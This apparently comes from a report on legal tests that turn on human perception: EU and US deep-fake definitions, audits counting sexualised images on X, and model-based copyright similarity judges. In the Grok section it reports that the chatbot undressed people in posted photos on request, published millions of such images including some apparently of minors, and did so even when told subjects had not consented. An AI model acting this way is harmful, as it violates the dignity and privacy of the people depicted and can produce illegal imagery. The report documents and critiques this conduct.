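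These figures probably understate how many people an unlabelled image would fool, because the participants knew that some of the images were fake and were looking for signs of it, unlike someone reading a newsletter. How suspicious people say they are is not much of a guide to whether they will be fooled. In *Bridging the Gap*, 89% of those who saw the special scenarios said they assume an image is AI-generated when they cannot decide, yet the group recognised only 40% of the AI images.

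The studies also provide little data on the people who most concern the Commission. Kim and Kim analysed only participants aged 20 to 69, which leaves out children and the oldest adults. Even within that range, the data on individual images are limited. The reanalysis includes 169 people in their forties, who each judged 10 of 140 AI portraits, so each portrait received about 12 judgments from this group. If 20% of those 12 people took a portrait for a photograph, the margin of error would be more than 20 percentage points. A company could not use data like these to check a model's predictions of how one age group would perceive one image.

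### Detecting a fake and predicting who will believe it

Most research on vision-language models, which take in both images and text, tests whether these models can recognise AI-generated images. But the definition of a deep fake in Article 3(60) of the EU AI Act depends on whether people would be deceived. Meding and Sorge (2024), in *What constitutes a Deep Fake?*, note that an image altered so that only an algorithm mistakes it for a real person is not a deep fake.

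A better detector can be a worse predictor of human reactions. Kim and colleagues gave 19 models 198 of the same portraits, along with four labelled examples. The best models from June 2026 only matched adults in their twenties and thirties. Four weeks later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 92.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 recognised all 132 AI portraits. A company that used Claude Fable 5 and assumed people could recognise the same portraits would clear all 132 as not deceptive, including the ones that many people in their sixties took for photographs.

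Models can also make the opposite mistake. The four late-2025 models that Tan and colleagues tested never called a real photograph fake, but on average they identified only 5.9% of the images from Gemini 3 Pro Image as fake, while people identified about half. A company that relied on these models to judge which images would appear authentic would label almost all of those images, including some that would not have fooled many people.

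Models also differ in which answer they tend to give. Claude Opus 4.8 classified 87% of all the portraits as AI-generated, while Meta's Llama 4 Maverick classified nearly all of them as real. Human participants did not favour either answer at any age. Two companies with identical images could therefore label very different numbers of them as AI-generated because they chose different models.

Models seem able to judge, to some extent, which images are convincing. In Tan and colleagues' study, the six image generators had almost the same order of difficulty for the models as for the human participants. Of the 19 models that Kim and colleagues tested, 15 were worse at recognising ChatGPT's portraits than those from Google's Imagen 3, as people were. But Tan and colleagues report that the errors of people and models were largely uncorrelated, while the four models' errors were strongly correlated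 with one another. A model may therefore help a company to identify a generator whose output needs care, but it is a poor guide to whether a particular image will fool people. Adding more models would not help much, because they tend to make the same errors.

Telling models whose reaction to predict had little effect in a small pilot by Kim and colleagues, who asked four models to judge 60 portraits as a typical person in their twenties or sixties would. Human accuracy drops by more than 22 percentage points between those ages. The models' accuracy stayed within 3.8 points of its level with a neutral prompt, and GPT-5.5 did slightly better when judging as someone in their sixties (90.0%) than as someone in their twenties (87.5%). The pilot did not include the stronger models released in July, but its results are consistent with Occhipinti and colleagues' finding that such prompts are a poor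 substitute for raters from the group itself.

Few researchers have tried to predict perceived realism directly. *Image Realness Assessment and Localization with Multimodal Features* (2025) calls the task underexplored and uses vision-language models to score how real an image looks and to map which parts look wrong. *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (2025), which addresses a related question, found that models' overall ratings of images align well with people's, but that particular attributes affect models' and people's ratings differently. Because the reasons for their ratings differ, models may stop agreeing with people when the kind of image changes.

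A direct test would show images to each relevant group in the setting where they will appear, record the share of people who take each image to be authentic, and compare those shares with the model's predictions. Participants should not know that they are looking for fakes. Until a model has passed such a test, it is safer for a company to use it to sort images for human review than to decide which ones can go without a label.

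### Is the definition too open?

Meding and Sorge argue that Article 3(60) leaves too much room for interpretation. They cite the concern that using "a person" instead of "an average person" greatly broadens the definition, because an image might convince a child but no adult. They also find it unclear what knowledge and abilities the person is supposed to have.

Meding and Sorge also object that there is no clear line between editing and faking, because every digital photograph has already been processed. Google's Best Take feature replaces a face in a group photograph with a better shot of the same person, taken within about ten seconds, so the result shows a moment that never happened. Most viewers would probably still call it authentic, but the person may have stopped smiling because the others were laughing at a joke at that person's expense. They conclude that such a photograph may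 well be a deep fake.

A formula would not settle such cases. Meding and Sorge edited one photograph in two ways, by adding a pistol and by slightly changing the brightness around a hand. They measured the size of each edit as the root-mean-square difference between the old and new colour values of the pixels. The result was 1.83 for both edits, although only the pistol changed what the picture meant. They use the example to criticise a separate exemption in Article 50(2), for AI systems that do not substantially alter the input, but the criticism applies equally to any test that counts changed pixels.

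The Commission limits the definition according to the circumstances of each case. A person who might be fooled counts only if they belong to the foreseeable audience. Minor edits, such as removing a passer-by or adjusting the lighting, usually do not create a deep fake, but heavier editing of the background in a news photograph may.

This answer is reasonable for a newsletter but much less useful for a public website, whose foreseeable audience includes almost everyone. It also does not clearly settle how Best Take should be treated. Reed Smith reports that the technology industry had hoped for a narrower concept than the one in earlier drafts but did not get it. The guidelines are not binding, and only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

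Meding and Sorge accept that the wording gives authorities and courts enough room to reach sensible decisions in individual cases. That does little to help a company with thousands of images, which needs to know how the wording applies to them before it publishes them.

### The Take It Down Act

The United States uses a narrower test for a more serious problem, the publication of intimate images without consent. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime, under certain conditions, to publish such images of identifiable people, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act covers an AI-made image, which it calls a digital forgery, if a reasonable person viewing it as a whole would find it "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction" of the individual.

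| Rule | Whose perception counts | Question | Effect of a "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 50(1) | An average member of the likely audience who is reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect | Is it obvious that this is AI? | The provider need not tell users |
| AI Act, Article 50(4) | The foreseeable audience, including those who are easier to deceive | Would this falsely appear authentic or truthful? | The company must disclose the use of AI |
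| Take It Down Act | A reasonable person | Is this intimate image indistinguishable from a real one? | Publishing it without consent can be a crime |

Suppose an AI-made image has a flaw that an attentive adult would notice but a third of older viewers would miss. The image could be a deep fake in the EU, while a defendant in the US would have a good argument that it is not a digital forgery. The difference makes some sense, because labeling an image is a small burden for a company and a conviction can send someone to prison.

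Studies of how well people recognise AI images are more directly relevant to the American test, which is whether a person could tell the difference. If attentive adults did no better than chance on a particular image, that would be good but not conclusive evidence that it is indistinguishable from a real one. A model's success at identifying the same image as AI-generated would prove nothing either way, since a reasonable person does not have the model's abilities.

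Under the narrower test, an obviously fake nude image falls outside the Act's definition of a digital forgery, even though it can still humiliate the person it shows.

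## Counting sexualised images made by Grok

The legal tests for deep fakes apply to one image at a time. In January 2026, researchers used models to sort millions of images.

From late December 2025, users of the social network X asked Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress or sexualise people in posted photographs, and Grok published the results from its own account. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, up from 311,762 in the previous nine. X limited the feature to paying users on 8 January. The following week it said it would stop Grok's account from making images of real people in revealing clothing.

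Four audits estimated how many of the images were sexualised. The auditors were the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group; AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates platforms; the New York Times, which did its own analysis for the article by Conger and colleagues; and Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher.

| Audit | Images | What counted | Share | Human checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
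| CCDH | Random sample of 20,000 from 4.6 million, 29 December to 8 January | A photorealistic person in a sexual position, in underwear, swimwear or similar, or with sexual fluids | 65% | Every image labelled as showing a child |
| New York Times | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% | A selection |
| AI Forensics | 20,000, from 25 December to 1 January | A person in "minimal attire", such as underwear or a bikini | 53% | 100 images, plus those labelled 18 or younger |
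| Oh | 24 hours, 5 to 6 January | "Sexually suggestive or nudifying" | 85% | Not stated |

Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* gives CCDH's definition. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that CCDH counted 12,995 sexualised images in the sample, including 101 that were likely to show children. Scaled up to all 4.6 million images, these counts give about 3 million sexualised images, including about 23,000 likely to show children.

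### Why the shares differ

The Times counted only women. In the AI Forensics sample, 81% of the people in minimal attire appeared to be women, so its figure for women alone would be about 43%, close to the Times's 41%. If the same proportion held in CCDH's sample, CCDH's figure would fall from 65% to about 53%, which would account for half of the gap between CCDH and the Times.

Much of the other half probably comes from what the classifiers were built to detect. Conger and colleagues link to OpenAI's moderation service, whose "sexual" category covers content meant to arouse. An ordinary picture of someone in a swimsuit meets CCDH's definition but might not trigger that category. The Times also called its estimate conservative.

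The difference in dates explains very little of this gap. CCDH's period began two days before the Times's, and the two totals imply that Grok posted only about 0.2 million images on those days. CCDH's share for the remaining nine days would be 63% if all of those images were sexualised and 68% if none were.

Dates matter more for AI Forensics, because its sampling period was almost over when the surge began. Its share of sexualised images is lower than CCDH's, possibly because users asked for different things in the last week of December, because CCDH also counted sexual positions, or because the two models had different thresholds for what counts as sexualised. Running both sets of questions on the same images would help distinguish between these explanations.

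Oh's 85% is the hardest to interpret. The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg article, gives Oh's count as about 6,700 sexualised images an hour but does not explain how Oh classified them. If those were 85% of the total, Grok was posting about 7,900 images an hour. The Times's total averages about 20,000 an hour. Output varied from day to day, but the difference suggests that Oh's collection missed many images, and the missing ones may have been less sexual.

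CBS News' *AI videos of child sexual abuse surged to record highs in 2025* (2026) reports a much lower estimate from Copyleaks, which makes AI-detection tools. Copyleaks estimated in December that Grok was producing about one non-consensual sexualised image a minute, while CCDH's estimate is 190 sexualised images a minute. Grok's total output was about 12 times higher in the period CCDH studied than in the nine days before 31 December. The remaining gap, a factor of roughly 16, would come from differences in method, including that Copyleaks tried to count only non-consensual images.

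These figures therefore measure different things and are not the ends of a single range. heise's *Analyses* combines two of them into "between 1.8 and 3 million sexualized deepfakes", but the lower figure excludes men, and neither audit established how many of the images were deep fakes of real people.

### What people checked

CCDH used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, to judge whether each image was photorealistic, whether it was sexualised and how old the people in it looked. According to Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026), the model had an F1 of 95%, and people checked every image of children to confirm that the subjects were clearly minors. A single F1 doesn't show how well the model made each of the three judgments, and a model that recognises swimwear well may be poor at telling a 17-year-old from a 20-year-old.

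The Times used one model to find women and another to decide whether an image was sexual. Its reporters then reviewed a selection of posts, but the article gives neither the number they reviewed nor the number of mistakes they found.

AI Forensics used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to answer its questions about the images. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) reports that a manual check of 100 images confirmed the shares for attire and gender. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the check would have exposed a very inaccurate classifier but could not distinguish a true share of 53% from one of 45%.

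Gemini also labelled 2% of the images, or about 400, as showing someone who appeared 18 or younger. Bouchaud examined these by hand and found 30 of young women or girls in minimal attire. A later policy brief, AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), describes the same 2% as showing people "appearing under 18". The difference in wording matters legally because an 18-year-old is an adult.

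### Correcting a share for classifier error

The formula from epidemiology that corrects a judge's total follows from adding up everything the judge flags. If the true share of sexualised images is p, then:

observed share = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

The first term is the sexualised images it catches, and the second is the other images it flags by mistake. Solving for p gives the correction:

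true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose that CCDH's model had a sensitivity and a specificity of 95% each. Then:

(0.65 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.60 / 0.90 ≈ 0.67

The corrected share is slightly higher than the reported one. Most of the images were sexualised, so the model had more chances to miss a sexualised image than to wrongly label an image as sexualised.

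The two rates of 95% are an assumption, since many combinations of sensitivity and specificity produce an F1 of 95%. But the F1 limits how wrong the total can be if it describes the "sexualised" label and the test images had about the same mix as the sample. The true share would be about 59% if all the model's mistakes were false alarms, and about 72% if they were all misses. Sampling error adds less than one percentage point in either direction. If both conditions hold, most of the images Grok posted in those 11 days met CCDH's definition.

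### Why rare images need human review

The same correction has a much larger effect on the images of children. The 101 images are 0.51% of the sample. Suppose they were simply the model's own labels, and that it had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.8%:

(0.00505 + 0.998 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.998 − 1) = 0.00305 / 0.898 ≈ 0.0034

The true share would be 0.34%, or 68 images instead of 101. Even with a specificity of 99.8%, the nearly 20,000 images in the sample that do not belong in the category would produce about 40 false alarms. A change in specificity too small for most tests to detect would therefore alter the result greatly.

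| Assumed specificity (with sensitivity of 90%) | False alarms in 20,000 images | Corrected number of images |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 112 |
| 99.8% | 40 | 68 |
| 99.5% | 100 | 1 |
| 95% | 1,000 | Impossible, because the model flagged only 101 |

We cannot work out the missing specificity from F1 alone, because F1 changes with how common the cases are. A model with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity has an F1 of 95% when half the test images are true cases, but only about 16% when 100 in 20,000 are.

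Human reviewers confirmed the images that CCDH counted as showing children, so few false alarms should remain among the 101, and the row for 100% is the most relevant. In that row, the correction raises the count, because the only mistakes left are the images that the model missed.

Images that the model missed are harder to find. If it missed 11, they are among the 19,899 images that it did not label as showing children, and a reviewer who checked a random 1,000 of these would probably find none. That result would still be consistent with a miss rate of up to about 0.3%, or 60 images. It would be more efficient to check all the sexualised images of people whom the model judged to be in their late teens or early twenties, plus a random sample of the rest.

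The law also limits who can do this work. Possessing an indecent image of a child is a crime in the UK, with narrow defences, so an ordinary research team cannot freely collect and inspect suspected cases. Red Hot Cyber reports that CCDH's team took precautions to avoid accessing child sexual abuse material. AI Forensics sent suspected cases to French regulators and to Point de Contact, an organisation that handles such reports.

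Even if every label were correct, chance would affect a count this small. Another random sample of 20,000 might easily contain 85 or 115 such images, and the 95% range for the total is about 19,000 to 28,000. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) states that "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material appeared on X. But 23,000 is CCDH's central estimate, not a minimum, and CCDH's category is broader than the legal category.

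### Apparent age as a legal criterion

For AI images, "appears to be a child" is close to the legal test. In England and Wales, the Protection of Children Act 1978 covers indecent pseudo-photographs, which are images that appear to be photographs. The Act treats a pseudo-photograph as showing a child, meaning someone under 18, if that is the impression it conveys. This applies even if some of the physical characteristics are those of an adult, as long as the predominant impression is of a child.

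This is a perception criterion because a person invented by a model has no date of birth, and so no true age to check a viewer's impression against. When a case goes to a jury, the jurors judge how old the person looks. In R v Land (1997), the Court of Appeal held that a jury is as well placed as an expert to judge whether the person in a picture is a child.

None of the audits applied exactly this standard. AI Forensics included people who looked 18, while CCDH's reviewers looked for subjects who were "clearly" minors, which would leave out many who looked 17. The choice matters because many images were near the line. Gemini's median age estimate for the women in the AI Forensics sample was 22.5.

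In a 2018 experiment by Colin Clifford and colleagues, 84 participants estimated people's ages from passport photographs and were wrong by about eight years on average. They tended to overestimate the ages of young faces, and each estimate shifted towards the age of the previous face. A reviewer looking through mostly adult images could therefore judge a teenager to be older than if they saw the image alone. Shuffling the images differently for each reviewer would reduce this effect.

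Specialised age-estimation software makes smaller errors. In 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology reported that the average error of the best programs on one large set of photographs had fallen from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1. Errors were almost always larger for female faces, which matters because most of the images show women. An error of three years is large for someone who looks 19. These results do not apply to general models such as Gemini Flash-Lite, or to the edited and invented people in Grok's images.

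Such tests compare an estimate with the person's real age, while the British rule concerns the impression an image gives of that person's age. A better benchmark would record how old viewers think the person looks, as APPA-REAL, a 2017 dataset by Eirikur Agustsson and colleagues, does for 7,591 ordinary photographs, with an average of about 38 guesses each. A similar dataset of AI images would show how well a model predicts apparent age, but not what a jury would decide. If 22 of 38 viewers thought that someone looked under 18, a model trained to predict the majority view would return "child", but a jury might well acquit because it must be sure before it convicts.

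The image must also be indecent, which jurors decide by recognised standards of propriety. A picture of a child in ordinary swimwear meets CCDH's definition of "sexualised" but is not necessarily indecent, so the audit did not establish how many of the 101 images would meet the legal test. CCDH also estimated that Grok made about 9,900 cartoon-style images of children. A different offence applies to such images, under the Coroners and Justice Act 2009, and it has its own conditions.

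### Consent and the law on intimate images

CCDH did not look at users' requests, so it could not separate edited photographs of real people from images of people Grok had invented. itmania.ro notes that CCDH gave no figure for the share of non-consensual images. But an AI-generated summary on the OECD's monitoring site, *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), describes all 3 million images as non-consensual.

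AI Forensics has some indirect evidence about consent. Of 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok, 95.3% were replies, and 97.5% of those replies came from someone other than the author of the original post. This fits the many accounts from women who found that strangers had altered their pictures. But the percentages cover every use of Grok, including factual questions, and a model judge found only that at least a quarter of the posts asked for an image. A picture in the original post may also show someone other than the person who posted it. To estimate the share of images made without consent, an auditor would need to draw a random sample of edited photographs and ask the people in them whether they had agreed to the edits.

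Lack of consent would not settle whether an image is illegal either. In England and Wales, it is an offence to share an image that shows, or appears to show, a person in an "intimate state" without their consent. The definition covers underwear and transparent clothing, but it is less clear that it covers an ordinary bikini, which both CCDH and AI Forensics counted. SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026) says only that the undressed images "may be considered" intimate image abuse.

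Specialist analysts can assess whether individual images are legal. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Dark web users cite Grok as tool for making 'criminal imagery'* (2026) reports that its researchers found criminal images of children that users of a dark web forum said they had made with Grok. This is stronger evidence of illegality than any of the four audits provides, but it does not show how common such images were, and the link to Grok depends on the users' claims.

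### What regulators did with the figures

Regulators acted before CCDH and the Times published the largest estimates on 22 January. According to an update from Ofcom (2026), the UK's online safety regulator, it contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. The European Commission ordered X on 8 January to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026, three days after AI Forensics published its results.

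Neither investigation depends on an exact count. Ofcom is examining whether X met its duties to protect people in the UK from illegal content. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* explains that the regulator will issue a provisional notice if it has reasonable grounds to believe X failed to comply, and X can then respond. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, very large platforms must assess and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". A rough estimate is enough to call that rating into question, whether the true number of suspected images was 15,000 or 28,000.

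The audits can also track change, because a classifier with a steady bias can still show a rise or fall. AI Forensics reports that the share of images with people in minimal attire fell from around half to below 10% by 13–14 January. Classifier error matters more at the lower level. If sensitivity and specificity were both 95%, a reading of 10% would correspond to a true share of about 5.6%. Error of this kind is still far too small to explain the drop.

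Investigators can study consent by running tests in which they control the facts. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites findings reported by Reuters that Grok still made sexualised images of people when users said the subjects had not consented. Such tests show how the system responds when told that consent is lacking, which no sample of published images can show.

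By mid-October, Ofcom had moved on to deciding whether X had met its legal duties. The European Commission's investigation was still open in early December.

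## Resemblance in copyright disputes

In a copyright dispute, judges and jurors decide whether one work resembles another too closely, but they must disregard similarities in elements that copyright does not protect. These include ideas, such as a school for wizards, facts, such as the events of a battle, and stock scenes, such as a love scene in the rain. The AI Act's resemblance condition for deep fakes has no such exclusions.

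In the United States, a copyright owner who proves copying must also show that the two works are "substantially similar" in the parts that copyright protects.

### The extrinsic and intrinsic tests

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, sets out its two tests in *Sedlik v. Von Drachenberg* (2026). A claimant must satisfy both.

Under the extrinsic test, the court sets aside unprotected elements and compares the rest objectively. A judge can sometimes do this before trial, and experts can help. Under the intrinsic test, jurors decide without expert help whether an ordinary reasonable observer would find the expression in the two works similar. The intrinsic test is a perception criterion, while the extrinsic test is closer to legal analysis.

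The court issued two decisions on 2 January 2026, and the extrinsic test settled one of them, Yonay v. Paramount. Hong explains in *Top Gun and all that jazz* that Ehud Yonay wrote a 1983 magazine article about the US Navy's fighter school, and the copyright owners sued over the 2022 film *Top Gun: Maverick*. The court set aside facts about the school, stock scenes and general themes as unprotected. The article's vivid prose and unusual structure were protected, but the film used neither, so Paramount won without a trial. The court also upheld the exclusion of the claimants' expert, who had not filtered out the unprotected elements and so relied heavily on shared facts and abstract ideas. A model judge that skipped this filtering would be just as unhelpful, for the same reason.

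The intrinsic test settled the other case. Jeffrey Sedlik photographed the jazz musician Miles Davis in 1989, choosing the clothes, lighting and expression and arranging Davis's fingers to suggest musical notes. In 2017 the tattoo artist Katherine Von Drachenberg, known as Kat Von D, traced the photograph to plan a tattoo for a friend, then did almost all the shading freehand. The jurors examined the tattoo on the friend's arm and found it not substantially similar to the photograph. The appeals court would not overturn their judgment of how the works would seem to an ordinary observer. Because Sedlik had to satisfy both tests and had failed the intrinsic one, the court did not consider the extrinsic one.

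### Criticism of the intrinsic test

Two of the three judges in Sedlik's appeal followed precedent but criticized it. According to Bloomberg Government's *Tattoo Copyright Case Sparks Calls to Replace 'Similarity' Test*, the intrinsic test comes from a 1970 dispute over greeting cards. Most elements of the cards, such as common phrases, were unprotected on their own, but the court found the cards similar in "total concept and feel". Judge Wardlaw objected that the Copyright Act does not protect concepts, and suggested dropping the test. Judge Johnstone accepted that the court had developed it for a good reason, to protect a work's full expression, but argued that it now gives jurors no legal standard to apply.

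The two tests also favour defendants. Lathrop GPM's *Judges Call to Fundamentally Overhaul the Ninth Circuit's Test for Copyright Infringement* explains that a judge can end a case early on the extrinsic test, but only a jury can apply the intrinsic one, so a claimant can almost never win before trial. Morgan Lewis' *Judges Criticize Ninth Circuit's Copyright Infringement Test in Concurring Opinions* (2026) adds that the imbalance continues on appeal, where defendants can often get a verdict reviewed under the extrinsic test, but claimants have almost no recourse once a jury finds no intrinsic similarity.

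On 9 June 2026 the Ninth Circuit vacated the Sedlik opinion and ordered a rehearing before a larger panel. Law360's *En Banc 9th Circ. Mulls Copyright Test Change In Tattoo Case* reports that Sedlik's lawyer urged that panel to end the intrinsic test. The IP Policy Institute's *Oct. 6 Panel on Sedlik* (2026) dates the argument to a few days before 7 October.

If the intrinsic test survives, a model standing in for it has to predict how ordinary observers react to whole works. Without that test, the harder task would be separating protected elements from unprotected ones, which even perfect predictions of observers' reactions would not accomplish.

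### Why a plain similarity score fails

Suppose an illustrator draws a poster of a pirate captain, and a rival company publishes its own pirate captain poster. We can list eight features of the original, treat them as equally important, and check which ones the rival's poster shares.

| Feature of the original | Protected on its own? | In the rival's poster? |
|---|---|---|
| A pirate captain | No, an idea | Yes |
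| Hat and eyepatch | No, stock | Yes |
| Parrot on his shoulder | No, stock | Yes |
| Treasure map | No, stock | Yes |
| Sunset at sea | No, stock | Yes |
| Flat, bright cartoon colours | No, a style | Yes |
| The captain's face, as the illustrator drew it | Yes | No |
| The detailed drawing of his ship | Yes | No |

The plain similarity score is 6 out of 8, or 75%, but it falls to 0 out of 2 after filtering. The posters look alike because both artists drew a pirate in a popular style, and neither can stop the other from doing that.

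Filtering feature by feature can also remove too much, because copyright can protect an original selection and arrangement of unprotected elements. The greeting-card company won on this basis in 1970. If the rival had placed the parrot, map and sunset in the same unusual composition, the illustrator would have an argument not covered by the table. In Yonay, the court looked for a shared "pattern, synthesis, or design" of this kind and found none.

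A score for the whole image can also be too low. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AMCR*, point out that a copied logo or other small element has little effect on the score when software averages similarity across the picture. If an exact copy of a protected logo fills 2% of an image and the other 98% has a similarity of 0.1, the average is (0.02 × 1) + (0.98 × 0.1) = 0.118, which makes the image look safe.

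### CopyJudge

Liu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CopyJudge*, tried to build the legal reasoning into a model judge. The system compares a copyrighted image with an AI-generated one, using GPT-4o at every step:

1. A model describes both images in words, including their composition, themes, colours and textures.
2. Another model removes elements that copyright probably does not protect, such as generic concepts and common patterns.
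3. Three models each score the similarity of the remaining elements from 0 to 1 and give a confidence level and a reason. They read each other's answers and can change their own, until their scores are close or they have finished five rounds.
4. A final model considers the scores and reasons and gives a single score. If it is above a threshold, the system labels the image as infringing.

The models that score the images also receive 18 example pairs with human scores (few-shot prompting), three from each level of a 0-to-5 scale. A full judgment takes about 89 seconds, compared with 12 for a single GPT-4o answer.

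Liu and colleagues tested the system on 4,000 image pairs from D-Rep, a dataset in which people had rated how similar the two images in each pair were. They counted a rating of 4 or 5 as infringement. They also made 60 images based on cartoon characters and 60 based on famous artworks, half infringing and half not.

| Method | D-Rep accuracy | D-Rep F1 | Cartoon accuracy | Artwork accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
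| Pixel-by-pixel distance | 27.4% | 0.42 | 51.7% | 50.0% |
| SSCD, a copy detector | 43.7% | 0.44 | 58.3% | 90.0% |
| PDF-Emb, trained on D-Rep | 79.9% | 0.57 | 61.7% | 81.7% |
| CopyJudge | 75.7% | 0.51 | 91.7% | 93.3% |

CopyJudge's result on D-Rep is weaker than it looks, because a judge that flagged nothing would have been right almost as often. The team set each method's threshold to give the highest F1, and a measure that cannot tell infringing pairs from the others gets its highest F1 by flagging nearly everything. The pixel measure evidently did this, which implies that about 27% of the pairs counted as infringing. A judge that flagged nothing would therefore have been right about 73% of the time. CopyJudge's accuracy and F1 together imply that it caught just under half of the infringing pairs, and that a little over half of the pairs it flagged were infringing.

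The much better results on cartoons and artworks depend on the judgment of the researchers, who picked the infringing and non-infringing images by hand. At least eight of the ten artworks, including the Mona Lisa and Botticelli's *Birth of Venus*, are out of copyright and free to copy, so "infringing" in this test means "recognisably based on a famous picture".

The D-Rep labels have a similar problem. People rated how similar the images were, not how similar their protected expression was, so a model that filtered correctly would sometimes disagree with them and score lower. Liu and colleagues used 200 of the pairs to measure what each component added to GPT-4o. Breaking down and filtering the images raised F1 from 0.42 to 0.45, while the human-scored examples alone raised it to 0.48. The differences and the sample are small, but the results are what one would expect if scores depend more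 on matching the raters' idea of similarity than on following the law.

CopyJudge's explanations do not always match its scores either. People rated one pair of pictures, both of colourful streets, 1 out of 5. CopyJudge gave the pair the equivalent of 4, but its explanation was that the pictures probably showed a common cultural scene, which made infringement less likely.

### Recognising famous characters

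Other researchers asked models directly whether an image infringes. *Can Large Vision-Language Models Detect Images Copyright Infringement from GenAI?* (2025) tested seven models on 1,000 AI-generated images, 200 for each of five characters. Some images showed the character, while others came from prompts designed to avoid the character but still shared a few features with it, such as a cape or a moustache.

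The models flagged almost all the infringing images, but also many non-infringing ones. The table gives precision, the share of flagged images that were infringing.

| Character | Share of images labelled infringing | Precision of Claude 3.5, no examples | Precision of GPT-4o mini, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider-Man | 41% | 42% | 58% |
| Batman | 51% | 51% | 54% |
| Iron Man | 44% | 43% | 52% |
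| Superman | 53% | 55% | 67% |
| Super Mario | 64% | 64% | 82% |

Claude 3.5 flagged nearly every image, so its precision is almost identical to the share of infringing images. GPT-4o mini did better when the prompt included labelled examples, but its figures for Batman imply that it wrongly flagged about 84 of the 98 harmless images. These models are now old, and newer ones may do much better.

When the researchers asked GPT-4o mini to justify its false alarms, it mentioned a cape, mask and dark colours for Batman, and a hat, moustache and overalls for Mario. Some of these are the stock elements that filtering should remove. But the justifications are weak evidence of what caused the errors, because the researchers asked for a plausible reason after the model had answered.

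Annotators, not lawyers, provided the human benchmark. For the 50 most ambiguous images, ten people who knew the characters judged whether each image resembled the target, and the majority decided the label. The paper acknowledges that this common-sense labelling does not apply the legal threshold for infringement. The labels show whether people recognise a character such as Batman. That is useful to a company that wants to avoid complaints, but it does not settle whether a court would find infringement.

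### Recognisable elements and pastiche in EU law

European courts also separate creative expression from ideas, but the CJEU has rejected for copyright the overall-impression test that EU design law uses. In December 2025, it ruled on two furniture disputes, Mio and konektra, and held that national courts must determine whether the later product recognisably reproduces creative elements of the protected work. Two tables can therefore make the same overall impression without infringement, and a product that looks different overall can still infringe if it contains a recognisable creative element of the protected work.

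Recognition is a matter of perception, but a court first has to identify the creative elements. A survey in which 90% of people say two tables look alike would not show which features they noticed, or whether the designer created those features.

Another long dispute, over a two-second sample from a recording by the German band Kraftwerk, has raised two questions about perception. In 2019 the CJEU held that a musician may use a sample without the record producer's permission if the changes make it "unrecognisable to the ear". The case later returned to the Court over pastiche, which EU law allows as an exception to copyright. The German Federal Court of Justice asked whether a work qualifies if it is recognisable as a pastiche to someone who knows the original and has the understanding needed to perceive a pastiche. A model tested against the judgments of random internet users would be a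 poor proxy for this much narrower audience, because many of those users would never have heard the original.

### PSALM

*Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (Scharrenberg and Sun, 2026) presents PSALM, a set of ten evaluators for comparing texts under EU copyright law. Six measure similarity in writing style, narrative voice, characters, plot, scenes and fictional world. The other four assess whether a text might qualify as parody, pastiche or quotation, or whether the texts share only stock material.

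Each evaluator divides its question into parts. For writing style, a model compares the two texts' vocabulary, sentence structure, rhythm, rhetoric, organisation and tone, choosing one of five labels for each. It then weighs the parts and chooses an overall verdict worth 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 or 1. Vocabulary and sentence structure count for 20–25% each, and tone for about 5%. Scharrenberg and Sun set the weights by judgment, drawing on case law and literary theory.

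PSALM was validated on five pairs of texts for each evaluator, each pair written to merit a different verdict. GPT-5-nano judged every pair five times. For every evaluator, at least 92% of the scores were within 0.1 of the intended score. The evaluators for characters and pastiche made the largest errors.

This shows that the model can recognise differences the designers deliberately wrote into the texts, but not that readers, lawyers or courts would give the same scores. Scharrenberg and Sun say that legal experts still need to validate the link between scores and infringement. An earlier system for comparing stories, AIStorySimilarity, has more direct support from readers. Scharrenberg and Sun report that its scores for plot and character correlated with human annotations at 0.72 to 0.85.

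The weighting also fits poorly with the CJEU's furniture ruling. Suppose a novel copies another's distinctive system of magic but has entirely different geography, history and customs. If the rules of magic carry 25% of the weight for world-building, a judge that followed the weights would give a score of about 0.25, close to the verdict for "somewhat different". But the magic system might be the kind of recognisable creative element that establishes infringement. An auditor should therefore look at the highest score among the parts as well as the overall verdict.

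For pastiche, PSALM relies on Advocate General Emiliou's 2025 opinion to the CJEU in the Kraftwerk dispute. Such opinions do not bind the Court, so anyone using this evaluator needs to check it against the Court's own case law. Two texts can correctly receive a high score for similarity in writing style without any infringement, because copyright does not protect a general style.

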